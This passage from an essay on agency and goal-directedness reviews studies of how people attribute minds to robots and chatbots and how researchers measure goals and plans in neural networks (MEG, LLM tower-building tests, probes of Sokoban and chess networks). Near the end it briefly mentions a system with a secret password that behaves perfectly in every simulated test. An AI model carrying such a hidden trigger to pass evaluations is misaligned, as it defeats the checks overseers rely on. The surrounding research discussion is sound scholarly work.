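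Adleberg uses other researchers' experiments, not her own, to connect mechanical explanation with agency. Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran (2007) gave people stories that explained a character's behaviour either by brain processes or by thoughts and desires. Readers of the brain version were less likely to say that the character had free will and moral responsibility. Adleberg infers that a mechanical description would also make people less likely to attribute conscious states. This inference goes beyond the experiment, because someone can doubt that a man has free will and still expect him to walk to the fridge because he is hungry.

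Adleberg's other evidence is a brain-imaging study by Jack and colleagues (2013). One task was to reason about what people in stories or videos believed and felt. The other was to solve mechanical puzzles, such as whether a flare fired straight up from a moving snowmobile will land in front of it if the driver then brakes. One network of brain regions was more active and another less active during the first task, and the reverse was true during the second. Adleberg infers that it is hard to think about a system mechanically and in terms of mental states at the same time. But the tasks were about different things, so the study doesn't show what happens when people think about the same system in both ways. Even if they can't do both at once, they may be able to switch, as a chess programmer does when she stops reading her program's code and plays against it.

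Robots are a difficult case for the AGENCY model. They move, respond and may have camera eyes, yet a survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found that people attribute a fair amount of agency to a robot but very little experience. Adleberg answers that we know robots are mechanisms and override our first impression. She suggests that a barista who had never heard of robots would take R2-D2 from *Star Wars* to be conscious. This may be right, but it makes the model hard to refute, because any refusal to attribute consciousness could count as an overridden inclination. A better test is to tell some people, but not others, how a machine works.

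### Explaining chatbots to people

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of computer science. They made three videos, each under five minutes long, based on Dennett's three stances. One explained how language models generate text, another described their uses as tools, and the third presented them as companions with intentions. A fourth group watched no video. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

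The companion group gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups together and 2.44 for people who watched nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that explaining the mechanism did not change beliefs about mental capacities. However, people who saw the mechanism video felt more positive about language models and more confident about using them than people who saw no video. The researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people nine months later, in August 2025, and the companion video again raised the ratings. This time they also tested how people used a chatbot's answers to factual questions, and those who had learned about the mechanism relied less on self-contradictory answers.

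This counts against a simple version of Adleberg's claim, but not decisively. Ratings of capacities such as having intentions had little room to fall, because that category of capacities averaged only 1.62 among people outside the companion group. All three videos also included the same short account of how language models learn from data, so even the companion group heard something about the mechanism. And people may have known before the study that a chatbot is a machine.

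It is also possible that people learned the mechanism but couldn't use it, since a five-minute account of text generation doesn't help anyone work out what a chatbot will write next. *Seeing Minds in Others* reports that people seem to fall back on intentional explanations when they are very uncertain and have no better explanation, such as when they know little about computers. If people give up intentional explanations when they get a better way to predict, a short video on text generation shouldn't change much, while an explanation of a light switch should.

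Questionnaires may also miss part of what people think. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) looked for signs of mental capacities in the explanations people expected robots to give, without asking directly whether robots have minds. Combined with earlier results, its findings could mean that people spontaneously see a mind even in a robot that doesn't look very human, but hesitate to say so when asked. Conversely, people may say that a chatbot is conscious without really believing it, as *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out.

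### An error or a useful choice

Experiments like these can show when people apply the concept of an agent, but not whether they apply it correctly. That depends on what an agent is, which surveys of users cannot settle.

One reading is that people's judgments are unreliable because irrelevant things affect them. Adleberg compares mechanical descriptions to a bad smell, which made people in one experiment judge others' conduct more harshly. She is criticizing thought experiments about consciousness, such as Leibniz's mill, in which we imagine a human body so large that we can walk inside and see only parts pushing one another. She argues that readers who see the body described as machinery will deny that it is conscious whether or not it is. The same objection applies to Block's machine with its stored conversations, since we learn how it works before we hear it talk.

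*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes a test for false attributions of consciousness to chatbots. Researchers would present the same language model through four different interfaces and ask people how likely it is to be conscious. Because the model would not change, sharp differences in the answers would come from how people judge. Waytz and colleagues, using payments, and Chen and colleagues, using videos, have already produced effects of this kind on judgments of mind.

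Such a result shows that something outside the system influences at least some people, but it doesn't show which group is mistaken. Adleberg's comparison is also flawed because a mechanical description can contain relevant facts, whereas we can't learn anything about someone's conduct from a smell. For example, if we know that Block's machine only looks up stored lines, we can predict that it will fall silent after an hour.

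On the other reading, people call something an agent when thinking about its goals is their best way to predict it. If so, the label depends partly on the observer's situation. People with money at stake have more reason to ask what a robot holding a plate is trying to do, and people who know a simple rule for a device have less reason to think about its goals. Waytz and colleagues found some support for this when they asked 42 people to write about a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes. Participants felt they understood and could predict these things better when told to describe them as humanlike rather than objectively, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

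But people can feel able to predict something and still predict it wrongly, and nobody checked the participants' predictions. The experiment with money doesn't help, because only the paid group made predictions. Asimo's replies were random, so thinking about its beliefs and desires could not help anyone guess the next one, yet visitors attributed the most mind to it when it was hardest to predict. That favours the view that unpredictability can mislead people. With the robot and the dishes, thinking about goals might have helped people predict what it would do. To find out, researchers could tell some people to think about its goals and others to think about its mechanism, then count how often each group predicts correctly.

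## Measurements on trained neural networks

A trained neural network is the nearest real counterpart to an obfuscated program. Its owner can run it, pause it, and read or change any weight, but can't tell from the weights what it will do. This obscurity is an unintended result of training, which adjusts millions or billions of weights to make the outputs score better, without favouring an arrangement that people can follow. The network's behaviour is still often easy to describe by a goal, as with AlphaGo's policy network. Unlike the 5,000-line thermostat, though, such a network usually has no known one-line rule that could replace it. Researchers have measured how well a goal predicts what these networks do, and have searched inside them for plans.

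### Scoring a goal against random choice

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and three co-authors, turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by assuming every option is equally likely.

The goal alone doesn't settle what to expect, because a system may pursue it well or badly. For every average payoff that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and his co-authors therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, this policy picks action a with probability

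p(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / (the sum of exp(β × U) over all options),

where U(a) is the expected payoff of the action. If β is zero, the choice is random. The larger β is, the more reliably the policy picks the best action, while a negative β favours the worst. MEG uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of Σ [ln p(action taken) − ln(1 / number of options)].

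The sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average is over what it actually does.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The payoff is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is 0.69, which makes the model mouse also go for the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. In bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1. A mouse that avoids the cheese four times out of five also scores 0.19, because it is unlikely to miss that often by chance.

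MacDermott et al. tested MEG on a grid of forty squares with a cliff along one edge. When they mixed more random moves into a good policy, MEG fell towards zero. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because more policies then reach the target by luck. But when they used a small neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the policy, MEG stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal fitted it better than the specified one.

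MEG compares a goal with random choice, whereas Orseau and colleagues compared goals with input-output rules, which made the thermostat a borderline case. If heating below 20 degrees is always the single best way to keep the room at 20, the thermostat gets the maximum MEG score of one bit per decision, or 24 bits for a day of hourly readings. The scrambled thermostat gets the same score. A high score therefore shows that a goal predicts the behaviour, but a short rule might predict it just as well.

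The score also depends on which variables the goal may refer to. The goal "do exactly this" would again fit every deterministic policy perfectly, so MacDermott and his co-authors let an observer limit goals to chosen variables, such as positions on the map. For the same reason, they think measuring how strongly a language model aims at its own text would reveal little.

### Effort and ability in language models

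A system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

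The models received three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high, and a measuring tool with random errors of about 10 percent.

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks as often as it likes, then stack the two tallest |
| Cognitive effort | Read the heights, then state how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height |
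| Plan and execute | Also build the towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and stray Wikipedia passages interrupt it |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance |

To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested it separately on each part of a task, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how a model with those errors would do on the whole task. In an invented example, towers of two random blocks average 15 centimetres, the model's towers would average 16.8 if it measured as well as it could, and they actually average 16.2. Its goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

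They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to 1, but both seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involve measuring. All eight models measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead with one per block and built a poor pair of towers. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a prescribed arrangement almost perfectly but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their scores were lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

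The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, as we would expect if the score reflects a lasting trait. But a low score may not mean that a model is less goal-directed overall. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to measure only directedness towards the goal in the prompt. All eight models are now at least a year and a half old. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these were hard to test because they kept inventing the environment's replies.

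A thermostat would score 1 on this measure, because it makes full use of its limited abilities. The measure shows how much of its ability a system devotes to a given goal, but doesn't test whether that goal is the right one to consider.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that learns the game by trial and error, without an explicit model of how the boxes move. It solves more levels if it has extra time to compute before moving. That suggests planning, but complicated rules of thumb might also benefit from extra time.

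In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guessed that a network of this design stores two facts about the future for every square of the grid: the side from which the player will next enter the square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. (Either can be "never".) They tested this by training probes, simple classifiers that read a feature from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while running. Each probe had only 160 parameters and took as input the activations for one square. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself, so the network must have done most of the predicting.

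When the decoded answers are drawn as arrows, they usually form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network began with a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the decoded plans matched its later moves better.

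They then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route to the solution, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the pattern that their probes had learned for "never" to the activations for the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted a success when the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate over 200 levels of each kind, both for these patterns and for random patterns of similar strength.

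| Layer of the network | Player goes the long way | Same, random pattern | Box goes the long way | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The effects of the random patterns varied widely, and some patterns must have worked quite often. Still, the results for the player's route are hard to explain unless the network uses the information the probes read.

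Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The probes and interventions support the claim that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which the network gives up a bad route. They also did not find a separate world model used by a search process, which Wentworth's version of agent structure would require. The plan is spread over the same activations that represent the board.

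### Chess moves found and then discarded

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through future positions. The network also plays well without the search, and Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether it considers future moves internally when it does. They took puzzles with one clearly best line of play and made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. Then they ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for a single square with those from the changed position. This did unusually large damage when the square was the one where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar effects up to the seventh move of the line,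 which seems to be near the network's limit. The strength of these effects varied greatly with the kind of puzzle.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether such look-ahead determines which move the network plays. They worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each of its fifteen layers. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the winning move ranked first partway through but not at the end, and 23,601 comparable puzzles that the network solved.

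The look-ahead also worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could decode the player's next move after the first in up to 79 percent of them, compared with 90 percent of the solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues also cut the connection that carries information from that later move's square back to the first move's square. In 61.6 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this changed the odds of the winning move more than cutting the other 4,095 connections of the same component together.

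Most of the forgotten moves were sacrifices, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its last layers put more weight on safety than its earlier ones. When the researchers shifted the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network found the winning move in 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made it solve 519 more and fail 129 it had solved before. The researchers then ran the search that produces the network's training targets on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search devoted 93.1 percent of its effort to the winning move, so the network's choices in these positions differ from what it would have been trained to play.

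An observer who knows that the network tries to win would wrongly predict the sacrifice, as would one who has discovered the look-ahead and assumes that it controls the output. The description "it plays like a strong but timid player" would give a better prediction. Audere calls this psychologizing, which means correcting a goal description for known habits. Here the researchers arrived at the correction partly by examining the network's internals.

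### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural scores with probes. GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, had to walk to a marked square on grids of up to fifteen by fifteen cells, with the whole grid given as text. It chose a best move every time on open grids and 66.6 percent of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

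It also solved every level that required a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were towards the key. The goal of reaching the marked square doesn't predict this. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games that keys are worth having.

Their best probe identified about 70 percent of the cells correctly from the model's activations. It located the model's own position and the target only roughly, on average within two steps. The researchers then checked whether the model's bad moves would have been good ones if the decoded map had been right, and on average 57.9 percent would have been. The map probably explains fewer mistakes than that, because two of the four directions often lead towards a target, so even a wrong map makes some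 bad moves look good by chance. Overall, the true grid accounted for slightly more of the model's moves than the decoded map did, averaging 86.9 percent against 82.5 percent over the five grid sizes. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they limited the decoded map to a single cell for each position. When they allowed several candidate cells, the decoded map accounted for more moves than the true grid, although having more candidates makes that easier.

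They could also read the model's next move from its activations 41.5 percent of the time before it started reasoning and 66.5 percent of the time after it had finished. Before the model reasoned, they predicted all of its first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1 percent of cases, though guessing long straight lines would do better.

Intervening on the activations worked much less well than in Sokoban. Changing a single layer where the probes read it had no useful effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. The activations contain the map, but nobody has shown that the model uses it to make its choices.

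### Does a plan confirm the goal or replace it?

If an agent is a system whose goal can be described briefly but whose parts cannot, then finding a plan inside a network makes the network less of an agent, because the plan lets us explain more briefly how it works. Most people would instead take the plan as the best evidence of agency so far. As with the scrambled thermostat, the definition wrongly treats illegible parts as a sign of agency.

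In Sokoban, we can predict from the goal that the boxes will probably end up on the targets, but we need the arrows to predict which box will go where. The arrows apply to only one level, so for the next level we have to run the network again and read new ones, while the goal description applies before we have run anything. We also recognise the arrows as a plan only because they lead to targets. So the plan replaces the goal description for some short-range predictions and gives us a reason to trust that description in unfamiliar levels, which is what Shah wanted. Bush and colleagues show examples of the network forming plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appear and disappear.

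Failing to find a plan would be weaker evidence than finding one. The researchers probed for two facts per square because those were the two they had thought of. Their probes would have detected nothing in a network that stored the same plan in encrypted form.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks we should wait for this kind of evidence before using the word "agent". Reinforcement learning researchers call whatever they have trained an agent. Turner points out that they adopted the word long before deep learning, without asking whether training produces anything that plans. He compares this to a detective calling one of the suspects "the criminal". He would call a trained network, together with a fixed way of sampling its outputs, a policy, and would call its computation agentic only if we found that the network searches ahead for ways to achieve a goal it represents internally.

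Turner leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning encourages the pursuit of goals, but he finds most of the usual reasons weak. One is that people use it for robots and video games, which seem to call for agents. He worries that calling a network an agent convinces people that it is one before they have seen evidence, and that they may feel safe about a network that learned only by predicting text because nobody calls it an agent.

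One reader replied that treating such systems as agents with unknown insides often helps to predict them, and guessed that this is where the word "agent" came from. The reader still agreed with dropping the word, because the fact that this helps prediction from outside doesn't mean the system plans inside. In the reader's view, only a running system with inputs and outputs can be an agent, and the policy itself is just a function.

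For Dennett, useful prediction would be enough to call a system an "agent", so he and Turner disagree about what the word should mean. Turner's usage has a practical advantage in cases like the forgotten chess puzzles, where people who had assumed a planner in full control would have been misled. The drawback is that, although the Sokoban network comes fairly close to qualifying as an "agent" by his standard, a well-obfuscated planner would remain a "policy" as long as nobody could read it, however reliably its goal predicted what it did.

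### Can either method be objective?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internals can give an objective measure of goal-directedness. One of their problem cases for MEG is a maze without cheese. Every path there is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that wants cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive. But as they note, MEG gives both mice a score of zero. MacDermott and his co-authors present the score as evidence about a goal, and the mice's behaviour can provide such evidence only if the maze contains cheese, so zero is the right score when it doesn't.

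Their second argument is that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese today, or just relief from hunger. Experiments can distinguish many of these goals, for instance by swapping the cheese for another kind of food, but never all of them, so a score is always relative to a particular list of candidate goals. This is a limitation, but two observers with the same list and data will calculate the same score.

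Next they put two mice in the maze, each of which reacts to the other. The causal graph then contains loops, and the calculations grow exponentially. A mouse can't react to a choice the other hasn't made yet, so dividing the race into short time steps removes the loops. We can also hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's surroundings. With either method, the calculation may still be too long to carry out, but that wouldn't show that there is nothing to measure; Rajcic and Søgaard similarly write that absence of measurement "isn't evidence of absence".

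They have two main objections to looking inside a system. First, different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Second, part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be finding cheese, although nothing in its head represents cheese. The second objection is valid up to a point, and it means that probes need to be combined with facts about the system's surroundings. Arghal and colleagues, who cite the paper, try to do this.

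To support the first objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. A classifier trained to identify a network's task from its raw weights did no better than chance, and they infer that goals "are not directly encoded". But anyone could identify the task by giving the network a few examples to sort. The weights contain this information in a form the classifier couldn't decode, just as an obfuscated program contains its function. The experiment is good evidence against one kind of probe, but not against methods that read activations and check the results by intervention, as Bush and colleagues did.

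Rajcic and Søgaard's last argument is that, on Dennett's view, several descriptions in terms of goals may work equally well, so a measurement shows only how well a system fits a modelling framework. Dennett himself accepted that the same data can contain several patterns, and still thought the patterns were real. How well a system fits a stated model can be a fact about both, just as whether a coat fits someone is a fact about the coat and the person. Rajcic and Søgaard do establish that the question of how goal-directed a system is has no answer until someone specifies which goals, variables and situations count. Abel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agency in general.

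They propose watching systems in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect goals, and recording things such as how persistently the systems act. They cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, which suggests to them that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. Simulation is a sensible precaution with a system that might be dangerous, but the observer still has to choose a candidate goal in order to measure persistence towards it. A simulation also covers only some possible inputs, and the thermostat with the secret password would behave perfectly in all of them.
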